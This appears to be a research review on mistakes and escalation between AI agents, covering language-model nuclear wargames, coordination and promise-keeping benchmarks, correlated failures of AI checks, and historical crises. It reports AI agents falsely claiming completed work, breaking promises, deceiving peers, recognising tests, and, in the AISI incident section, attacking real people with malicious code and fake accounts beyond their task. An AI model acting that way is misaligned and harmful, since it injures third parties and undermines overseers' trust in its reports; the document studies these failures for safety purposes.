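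The worst forecasting errors came in games with a deadline. In one, Claude was close to total victory on the second-to-last turn. It had seen GPT-5.2 make a nuclear threat without following through, and it forecast a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy cities (850) and won. In another, Gemini expected all-out conventional war (100), but GPT-5.2 chose the campaign of tactical strikes that became all-out war by accident. Gemini had misjudged GPT-5.2's choice by 625 points, and the accident added another 275 to the error.

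GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. An opponent that had watched it hold back while there was always another turn had learned little about what it would do on the last turn. This is another case of weak identifiability, since GPT-5.2's restraint was consistent with both caution and waiting. Payne can't be sure that the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

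### Did nuclear threats work?

Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration and anything more severe. For tactical nuclear use and above, Payne reports 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. His summary for general readers gives 25% for tactical use, which matches neither figure.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. That may be right, but a threat's deterrent value depends on the difference it makes, and Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary actions. A rate of 10% would mean that nuclear actions had some effect, while a rate of 40% would mean that they made matters worse.

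Opponents de-escalated after 27% of explicit conditional threats. GPT-5.2 made 241 such threats and seldom followed through, while Claude made 34 and followed through more consistently. Opponents still de-escalated at nearly the same rate, after 27% of GPT-5.2's threats and 29% of Claude's.

The rules also gave the models little reason to back down. The side that took the harsher action gained territory in proportion to how much harsher it was, so a side that de-escalated alone would usually lose territory. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the rules rewarded using one. This may help explain why no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne finds this puzzling, and suggests that training may have made surrender harder to learn than escalation.

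### What the tournament can't settle

The models were playing roles, and their instructions pushed them towards violence. One side's instructions described the rival leader as prone to dramatic gestures, and the other's described its rival as obsessed with credibility and potentially dangerous when challenged. In the scenario where Gemini chose all-out war, the instructions stated that the side that struck first would probably survive and that failure to act first meant "certain destruction". Gemini's choice therefore does not necessarily show a preference for nuclear war.

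Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings. For example, he argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, based on one game in which two copies of Claude found each other highly credible and reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But in another game, two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and spent 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

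The most important gap for the study of errors is that Payne ran no games without accidents. The accident rule itself allows a limited choice to turn into all-out war, but the tournament doesn't show whether accidents also made opponents more violent afterwards. Testing this would require running the same scenarios without accidents, and again with accidents announced to both sides.

All three models have since been superseded, and there does not seem to be a published replication with newer ones.

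### Where the escalation comes from

Worries about escalation in AI wargames date back at least to 2024, when Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common.

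League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected the same result but did not get it at first. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When League and Dawson finally told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

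League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives a game sets, not from the models' dispositions. They attribute a rival explanation to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, that models learn from texts full of deterrence theory and coercion, with much less about how crises wind down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both could be true, since a model told to win might draw on what its training taught it about winning.

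These experiments often instruct the model to win. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tells the model that its leaders expect it to "WIN", that only its side has nuclear weapons, and that launching them brings immediate victory. If a model recommends launching under those rules, that is weak evidence of how it would handle a dispute in which nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone.

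*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of running whole games. It used 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all (58%).

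These results look much milder than Payne's in large part because they are counted per decision rather than per game. A game with dozens of decisions gives each side many chances to use a nuclear weapon at least once. Jensen and colleagues' models also faced no opponent that had just escalated against them.

Answers were the same across all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed between runs. An agent that tries to predict its opponent by simulation could therefore have a perfect copy of it, ask the right question, and still get a different answer from the one the opponent would give. Three of the eight models also made nuclear choices more often when the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

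### Misunderstandings without a conflict of interest

It is hard to tell a mistake from a ruthless strategy in a wargame, but easier when the agents have the same goal.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The features were compatible, but the agents' changes often overlapped. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both jobs. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

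The researchers examined 50 failures to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines of the code and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the finished program. In the remaining 26%, agents failed to communicate, for example by leaving a direct question unanswered.

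The largest group is the most troubling for disputes between agents, because these agents had the information they needed and did not use it. Much of the theory treats a wrong model of the other side as a lack of information, which honest communication could supply. Messages reduced the number of clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values the code should use.

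Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) studied a task closer to bargaining in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*. Two agents shared a limited stock of resources, and each had private projects that needed a certain mix of them. The agents exchanged messages and then placed their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, both got nothing for that round. This has the same structure as two agents committing to incompatible demands.

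The agents overdrew the stock in 15.7% of rounds. The rate was 6.9% when their goals were fully compatible and 24.7% when their goals conflicted most. Weak reasoning can't explain this, because the researchers kept only scenarios that every model could solve alone with full information. When goals conflicted most, letting copies of the same model exchange messages cut overdrawing from 78% of rounds to about 30%.

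Pairs of different models did better than pairs of copies. When goals conflicted most, pairs of different models overdrew in about 19% of rounds on average, compared with about 30% for pairs of copies. In a game like Chicken, two agents that reason identically may both go straight, and something similar may have happened here. Yao and colleagues suggest that differences in behaviour help when goals conflict.

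The agents usually recovered quickly. In 83% of the rounds right after an overdraw, they earned some reward. A clash in this game wastes one round out of four, so the agents could learn from it. An agent that carries out a devastating threat by mistake may not get another chance.

### Broken promises and impossible ones

A threat also contains a promise, since the target complies only if it expects compliance to prevent the harm. How far can one agent rely on what another announces?

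*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six standard games for three to five players. In one game, players decide how many fish to take from a lake that collapses if the group takes too many. A model learned what every player, itself included, had publicly promised to do, and then privately chose an action. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases, and in most of those cases their written reasoning showed no awareness of doing so.

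The figure probably overstates how often such models would break their word in practice. The researchers assigned the promises instead of letting the models make them, and tested every possible combination, including promises that no sensible player would make. Some of the broken promises left the group no worse off. In Payne's games, where the models chose their own announcements, Claude's actions came within 50 points of what it had announced 72% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Gemini.

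Most of the broken promises served the model's own interest. Like the uncommitted threatener in the first worked example, such an agent would often be bluffing when it threatened to do something against its own interest. The danger would then come mainly from agents that can bind themselves to carry out their threats, and from targets that can't tell which kind of agent they face.

Agents can also deceive each other without a conflict of interest. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents based on GPT-5.4 in a simulation where they gathered resources and talked freely, with no mention of strategy or deception. They classed 28.7% of messages among agents with fully aligned goals as deceptive, compared with 21.7% among competitors and 19.3% in mixed groups. An agent that treated a false message as proof of hostility would often be wrong in such a setting.

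An agent may also promise something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines promises to users, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that won't run again until the user writes. When four small open models had no suitable tools and no description of their own limits, they made promises they had no means of keeping in 37.2% of responses and claimed to have done something they hadn't in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. The automatic checker sometimes flagged acceptable replies, but Tang and colleagues calculate that the true failure rate was at least 31.5%.

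OpenAI's much more capable GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, and in 1.7% when the prompt described the model's limits. It also judged its own answers, so its failure rates are not directly comparable with those of the other models. Between agents, an empty commitment of this kind could be worse than a lie, because the agent that made it might expect its threat to be carried out, or its safeguard to work, and plan accordingly.

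### Taking a real situation for a test

An AI agent can mistake a real attack for a test, because developers train and evaluate it largely in artificial situations. NORAD made the opposite mistake in 1979, when it took test data for a real attack.

The clearest case so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026 during a routine test of hacking ability. AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 instances of this behaviour, involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

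In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported no resulting harm. In a diagram reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, AISI describes the project as "a mistaken target". The agent had searched the open internet and chosen a target unrelated to its task.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and Willison was not surprised that they attacked real targets under those conditions. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes a statement that the institute could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

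In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the target was fictional. The attack rate did not fall when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when AISI asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

One explanation is that the model didn't believe what AISI told it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a test. If half of all tests contain a claim that the target is real, and every real situation does too, the claim lowers that estimate only to

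0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 82%.

The more realistic developers make their tests, the less an agent can learn from being told, truthfully, that the stakes are real. The other explanation is that the model would have pursued its task whatever it believed. The replay doesn't show which explanation is right, but under either one, warning an agent that the stakes are real would be a poor safeguard.

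Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays. Their output also included more frequent statements that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may reflect suspicion of a test instead of better conduct. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It found that such reasoning had become less common in its later models and credited changes in training. Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe.

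Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI told it that a real person was the target. The models in Payne's wargame tournament could probably tell that their nuclear strikes would kill nobody, but given AISI's finding, it would be unwise to assume that a model will be more careful in a real crisis.

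## Whether more capable agents would make fewer costly errors

Many of the mistakes in these experiments look fixable. An agent that took in what its partner told it and kept its promises would have avoided most of the failures in CooperBench, and newer models have already replaced the models used in Payne's wargames. Costly errors might therefore gradually disappear as agents improve.

### The case for optimism

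Better sensors would make threateners much less likely to punish obedient targets. In the earlier alarm example, a threatener with a threshold of 2.5 punished about one obedient target in 160. If a better sensor moved the average reading after a refusal from 2 to 4, the threatener could raise its threshold to 4.5. It would then catch the same share of refusals but punish only about one obedient target in 300,000.

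Human judgment is also a low standard for AI agents to beat. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear deterrence has always relied on doubtful assumptions about human rationality. Infobae's *El mundo debe tomar conciencia de los riesgos de la IA* (2026) concedes that, in theory, AI could be more precise than any person and would never act in anger, but it ultimately sides with the pessimists.

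Developers could prevent many execution errors by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such proofs have worked well for compilers, which translate programmers' code into machine instructions. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose core has been proven correct, for about six years of processor time and found no case where that core translated code wrongly. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, developers could require one for any program that can carry out a threat.

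AI agents might also be able to share information that governments have to hide. Japan could not prove its strength to Russia in 1904 without revealing its plan of attack. Clifton suggests that two AGIs in this position could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides needed to know to reach a deal.

Sometimes, when targets can prove what they have, a threatener can learn even about those that offer no proof. In the earlier example, a target with backups would gain by proving it had them, so the threatener could infer that any target offering no proof had no backups.

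Finally, a capable agent would allow for its remaining errors before making a threat. Suppose a threatener demands 30 but would lose 1,000 by carrying out the threat, because the target would hit back. If it harms paying targets by mistake 4% of the time, each threat brings in 30 but loses 40 on average, so a threatener that knew its error rate would not make the threat.

This is a strong case, but its last part covers only the threatener's own losses. If the threatener loses 10 instead of 1,000 by carrying out the threat, its expected loss at the same error rate is only 0.4 per threat. It will make the threat, however well it foresees how mistakes will harm its targets.

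### The power to fight may come first

Clifton accepts that AGIs may become much better than people at making commitments and disclosing information, but gives three reasons they might still fight.

Early AGIs, or the systems just before them, might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or design a successor that others can trust. During that period they may be little better than people at avoiding war.

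A competing agent may also lose out by making itself transparent. Suppose two rival agents face a 10% chance of a conflict in which each would lose 100. They can remove the risk if both pause to make themselves transparent, but an agent that pauses alone loses 15 to its rival and the risk remains.

| | Rival pauses | Rival does not pause |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pauses | 0 | −25 |
| Agent does not pause | +5 | −10 |

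The table gives the agent's expected payoff. Each agent does better by not pausing, whatever the other does, so both end up with −10 when they could have had 0. To avoid this, they would need a way to commit to pausing together, which they may not yet be able to do.

The third reason would apply even to very advanced agents. An agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others can discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of compute, and they may struggle to verify that they are simulating the real agent. Better modelling may not help if opponents become more complex at the same rate. This reason seems the least certain of the three, because even a very complicated agent can delegate its threats to a simple program that others can read. They would then have to check that the agent had no other way to attack, which might be easier than predicting everything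 it would do.

These replies concern agents of similar ability. The difficulties may be greater between AI systems and people, since people can't offer copies of themselves for inspection. Goldstein adds that people can't see how AI systems reach their decisions, and that the two may draw different conclusions from the same information.

Partial progress could even make matters worse. In the first worked example, a threatener that can't commit to carrying out its threats makes none, and one that can commit and knows exactly what its target will do makes only threats that the target won't refuse. A threatener that can commit but still misjudges its targets will sometimes have to carry out its threats. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could embolden agents in this way and increase the total losses from conflict.

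Better disclosure also does not fully solve the problem of incompatible commitments, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. A writer who claimed that a superintelligence could easily avoid this problem later came to doubt that claim.

### Fewer errors per interaction, but more interactions

Suppose people conduct 1,000 dangerous negotiations a year and 1% of them end in a damaging error, for a total of 10 errors. AI agents might cut the error rate 100-fold but negotiate 1,000 times as often. They would then make 100 errors a year instead of 10. More generally, if the error rate falls by a factor of k, the number of interactions rises by a factor of m and the average damage per error rises by a factor of s, total damage is multiplied by ms/k.

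The number of possible disputes could grow very quickly as the number of agents rises. The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs, while 1,000 AI agents would form 499,500. Most of those pairs would never threaten each other. Many of their interactions would be small purchases or scheduling requests, and frequent minor errors would give developers a chance to fix faults before they caused serious damage. The number of threats that could do great harm is therefore a better measure of the risk than the number of pairs.

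Greater reliability could itself increase that number. The threatener that stood to lose 1,000 made no threat when its error rate was 4%. At 2%, it would gain 30 and lose 20 on average, so it would start making the threat, and the share of targets it harmed by mistake would rise from zero to 2%. Further improvement would lower that share, but never quite to zero.

The average risk of nuclear war can rise even if powerful AI is as likely to reduce it as to increase it. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the view that the risk is equally likely to fall tenfold or rise tenfold. If the annual risk is now 0.1%, those two outcomes are 0.01% and 1%, which average about 0.5%, five times the present risk.

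### Checks that fail together

A second check can catch many errors if it fails on different occasions from the first. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1%. Two copies of one model may miss the same 10%, in which case the second adds nothing. If each check misses a share p of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

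With p at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 5.5%.

Greater capability may raise the correlation ρ between the checks' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. Suppose that as models improve, each check's miss rate p falls from 10% to 5%, but ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The share of errors that both checks miss would rise from 2.8% to 3.1%, even though each check would miss half as many errors as before.

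*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. By comparison, 15 models that erred independently and were each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority more than 99% of the time.

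Buying the checks from different companies may not prevent them from making the same errors. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers also share wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may have the same weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways.

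*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such findings depend heavily on how one defines independence. Models may fail together just because some questions are hard, and the apparent excess agreement can virtually disappear once researchers account for this. That helps explain the shared failures, but they limit the value of a second check whatever their cause. If one false alarm in ten is convincing enough to fool every model, both checks will miss that 10%, however different the models are.

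Shared errors can be useful in bargaining, though. Suppose two agents both think the first has a 70% chance of winning a war, when the true figure is 50%. They can still agree on a settlement because their estimates match. For a similar reason, Goldstein recommends designing AI systems to analyse information as people do. So it may be best for rivals to reason alike, with each one's decisions checked by a different kind of reasoning.

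### Errors that a rival causes

An agent can learn the patterns of ordinary noise, but a rival that wants to mislead it can change methods as the agent learns. Many experts consulted for a 2018 RAND study of AI and nuclear war feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI system by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs.

Better AI also helps forgers. In 2022 a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* summarises an article in which Erin Dumbacher warns that a fake could convince a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy was about to strike first. More capable agents will make fewer errors of this kind only if detection improves faster than forgery, and there is no general reason to expect that it will.

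The trader Navinder Sarao created a well-documented case of deliberate noise in financial markets. He used a program that placed large sell orders for futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. He meant to cancel the orders before anyone could accept them, and the false impression of heavy selling pushed prices down. On 6 May 2010 the program ran for more than four hours and changed its orders over 81,000 times. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the order book. He cancelled them shortly before the steepest part of a market crash. The authorities took years to identify him (Fortune, 2016).

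### What the Flash Crash showed about speed

That crash, known as the Flash Crash, lasted about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. It begins with a mutual fund company using a program to sell 75,000 identical futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

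High-frequency traders, who use software to buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and resold them to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the report's figures for one 14-second period, in which these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but many of these trades were the same contracts being resold repeatedly, and they still counted towards the volume that set the selling program's pace.

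The price of the contracts fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and soon began to recover.

The causes of the crash are still disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern as on the previous three days. Together with the slower market makers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. The data company Nanex has argued that the mutual fund's program only placed orders that waited for buyers, though other researchers found that half of its orders were for immediate sale at the market price.

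If Kirilenko and colleagues are right, the fast traders' programs were working normally, and making each of them more reliable might not have prevented the crash. In an article for LSE, Kirilenko and his co-authors mention a similar disruption in the market for American government bonds in October 2014.

The same thing could happen between agents that threaten each other. If each agent answers the other's alert level with one 10% higher, the level rises tenfold in about 24 moves. At one move a day, officials have more than three weeks to notice, but at one a second they have 24 seconds. Speed can also help with corrections. India took 48 hours to confirm that its missile launch was an accident, and two agents with a trusted channel could exchange that explanation almost at once. Speed becomes dangerous when agents can act faster than they can explain themselves and be believed.

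However, the market had protections that hostile agents would probably lack. One exchange could halt trading in these contracts for everyone at once. Exchanges also later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in other securities, which had gone through at least 60% away from their prices minutes earlier, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. But an agent that can survive an attack and still retaliate has less need to act quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on nuclear stability will depend fundamentally on this ability.

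### RAND's wargame

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which includes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous weapons. China let AI make many decisions and had people aboard much of its equipment, while the United States and Japan had people make the decisions and used more uncrewed equipment.

Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of the uncrewed ones. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths in the game. China fired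 missiles at the allied fleets, which withdrew, and China declared victory. The Americans said afterwards that they would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those showing that an opponent wanted to de-escalate. In Fukuda's account, though, the turning points had less to do with speed than with two problems that faster communication would not have solved. The Americans could not interpret a move that China's AI had recommended, and China may have seen little risk in destroying equipment with nobody aboard.

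The game also suggests why competition might favour the more dangerous arrangement. The allies' approach was less likely to cause escalation, but it left China with the initiative. Infobae argues that armies will let AI make at least some decisions because those that refuse will lose to those that don't.

This was one exploratory game about conventional war, and other players might have chosen differently. It also predated modern language models, which are much better at interpreting what people mean. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* more reassuringly concludes that the balance of AI capability between two sides is unlikely to change how much escalation risk they perceive. But players can perceive little risk in a very dangerous situation, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

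Many governments promise to keep a "human in the loop" for nuclear decisions, but this promise may mean less than it seems to. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asks how to define the phrase and whether it would cover a president who was only being informed. A person who has only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation can do little to check it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that people can also be the main source of danger.

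### When hesitation prevents harm

Some human weaknesses may reduce conflict. People lose their nerve, put off terrible decisions and fail to carry out their threats. An AI agent that always carried out its threats would remove this margin of safety.

Suppose a threatener demands 30, threatens a harm of 100, and wrongly decides to punish 1% of the targets that comply. It also hesitates, failing to carry out some of the punishments it has decided on, whether or not they are justified. The target knows how often the threatener hesitates.

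| Chance that the threatener fails to follow through | What the target does | Chance that the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | pays | 1% |
| 50% | pays | 0.5% |
| 75% | refuses | 25% |
| 100% | refuses | 0 |

A threatener that hesitates half the time still gets its money and harms half as many targets by mistake. If it hesitates 75% of the time, the target refuses to pay, and harm becomes far more likely than with a threatener that never hesitates. This assumes that the threatener doesn't realise how weak its threat has become. If it did, it would expect to lose 2.5 and would not make the threat.

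So hesitation is safest when it is mild, or when it is so strong that the threats are empty. It would help more if it affected mistaken punishments more than justified ones, as Petrov's doubts did. A more capable agent might learn to hesitate mainly when a punishment would be a mistake, but developers who reward agents that do what they announce could easily train the hesitation out of them.

### Evidence that would separate the positions

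Researchers could test some of these disagreements by running the same disputes with two old models, two new ones, and one of each. If capability itself prevents errors, two new models should have fewer accidental conflicts than two old ones. If errors come from the difficulty of modelling an equally complex opponent, two new models should do no better, although a new model should predict an old one well.

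Developers could also test whether agents become able to verify a rival's commitments before they become able to disable its computers. Clifton's worry about timing would be much weaker if verification consistently came first.

The important measurement for checks is how often they all fail on the same case, including cases that a skilled forger has prepared. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses this joint failure rate instead of each model's separate accuracy. To study speed, researchers could vary only the time allowed for each move.

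Very low error rates will be hard to establish by any method. If an agent makes no errors in N independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 flawless trials. An agent with that error rate could still make 100 mistakes in a million real disputes. Showing that it would average no more than one mistake per million disputes would take about three million flawless trials. Even that many trials would be weak evidence about real disputes if the agent could tell they were tests and behaved differently.

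## Ways to limit the harm

Some measures make errors rarer, and others reduce the damage each one does. On average, halving the number of mistaken punishments helps a target as much as halving the damage from each one. However, making errors rarer leaves the remaining ones as destructive as before, and agents may take more risks if errors do less damage.

Second checks before retaliation, forgiving strategies, collaborative game specification and better communication can all prevent errors or stop one error from causing more.

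### Hotlines and advance notice

After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union moved their talks about a direct line out of a slow multinational disarmament committee and agreed on the Moscow–Washington hotline in June 1963. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 later hotlines, including one between India and Pakistan from 1971 and one between the United States and China from 1998.

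In 1971 the superpowers also promised to tell each other at once about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give advance notice of missile launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement made notice of ballistic missile launches routine. Its stated purpose was to reduce the risk of nuclear war starting "as a result of misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force*).

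The 1988 agreement still operates, although relations have deteriorated badly. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had provided for notifications, data exchanges and inspections, according to Global Issues' *UN chief warns of ‘grave moment’ as final US-Russia nuclear arms treaty* (2026). Both countries run risk reduction centres that exchange messages. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reports that staff test the line with human contact every two hours.

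Russia and China have a similar launch agreement, which Russia's parliament extended to 2030. A wider code of conduct has 145 member states, not including China, North Korea or Pakistan. China has resisted a formal agreement with the United States because it worries about revealing its operations, though it did notify Washington before testing a long-range missile over the Pacific in 2024. More ambitious schemes, such as a joint American and Russian centre for sharing warning data, failed because of disagreements over missile defence and a lack of trust. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longest.

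Advance notice of missile tests lets officers dismiss the false alarms those tests cause, so each remaining alarm is more likely to be real. In the earlier base-rate example, a sensor produced 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so 9% of its alarms were real. If tests cause half of the false alarms and officers have notice of them, 99 of the remaining 599 alarms are real, or 17%. Officers should then take the remaining alarms more seriously, but this makes a lost notice more dangerous. Norway's letter to Russia in 1995 never reached the radar crews, and a crew that is used to receiving notices has more reason to fear a launch without one.

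Communication channels also limit harm only if the parties use them. India and Pakistan had a hotline and a 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents when India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022, yet India took 48 hours to confirm the accident. The agreement may not have applied because the missile was unarmed, but India could still have telephoned.

### Making "it was an accident" believable

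An aggressor would also call its attack an accident, so the claim alone is weak evidence. In an earlier example, a target that met the demand and suffered the harm anyway estimated a 34% chance that the threatener was malicious. If malicious and ordinary threateners would both apologise, an apology leaves that estimate unchanged. If ordinary threateners always take some action that a malicious one would copy only one time in ten, the target can lower its estimate to about 5% after seeing that action.

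Paying compensation could work in this way. Suppose an aggressor gains 40 from an attack that does 100 in damage to the target. If it has to pay 100 to support its excuse, it loses 60 overall. Compensation also gives threateners a reason to prevent accidents. When the harm was 10,000, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% saved the threatener only 0.09 per threat. If it had to pay for the damage, the same cut would save it about 90.

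The threatener could deposit compensation with a third party in advance, so that a target harmed by mistake after complying doesn't have to rely on the threatener's goodwill. However, a target that refused the demand would also claim that it had complied, so the third party needs reliable evidence of compliance. Some harms are also too large to compensate, and a target that has been destroyed can't collect the money.

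A quick warning can also be good evidence that an attack was accidental. An agent that reports a misfire while there is still time to stop it, and explains how, gives up the advantage of surprise, which few aggressors would do. Logs are less convincing because, even if they show that a software fault launched the attack, an aggressor could have planted the fault.

If honest agents always reported their accidents, opponents could take silence as a sign of malice. In Payne's wargames no model reported any of the 46 accidents, so opponents could not use silence to tell an accident from a deliberate act.

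The main objection to accepting excuses is that agents will abuse them. Some players in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues defected in the hope that their partner would blame the computer. If honest agents err in 1% of dealings, each has only about a 0.3% chance of five or more accidents in 100 dealings, so a target could accept four excuses and treat the fifth accident as deliberate. An aggressor could then attack four times unpunished, which is tolerable only if each attack does little damage.

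### Tiered commitments

Agents could agree in advance on what happens if they commit to incompatible demands. Clifton suggests a hierarchy of commitments, in which agents whose commitments clash at one level bargain again at the next.

In an earlier example, two agents each tried to commit to demanding 90 of 100 units, with an even chance of success. The table shows what happens if a clash leads to another round with the same demands and chances, instead of leaving both with nothing.

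| Rounds available | Chance of a final impasse | Each agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 37.5 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 46.9 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 49.2 |

These figures assume that a clash in one round does not make a clash in the next more likely. But agents that disagree about what is fair may well clash in every round.

Like a right to withdraw, a second round makes agents more willing to risk a clash. If the second round is worth 37.5 to each agent, the demand above which trying to commit beats yielding falls from 75 to about 56, so an agent that would have yielded to a demand of 60 now makes the same demand itself. If the two had a convention about who gives way, the chance of a final impasse rises from zero to about 6%.

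### How surrogate goals work

Tiered commitments are meant to prevent a final clash, while a surrogate goal makes a threat less damaging if the threatener carries it out. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who fears death threats and therefore starts to care intensely about keeping a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across from existing.

In the first worked example, a threatener demands 30, threatens a harm of 100 and would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. To apply the same idea there, the target's owner first chooses an outcome that does the owner no harm, rarely happens by itself and would make the threatener lose about 10 by bringing it about, perhaps the creation of a platinum sphere. The owner then designs the agent to respond to a threat to make the sphere exactly as it would respond to a threat of losing 100, and lets threateners verify this.

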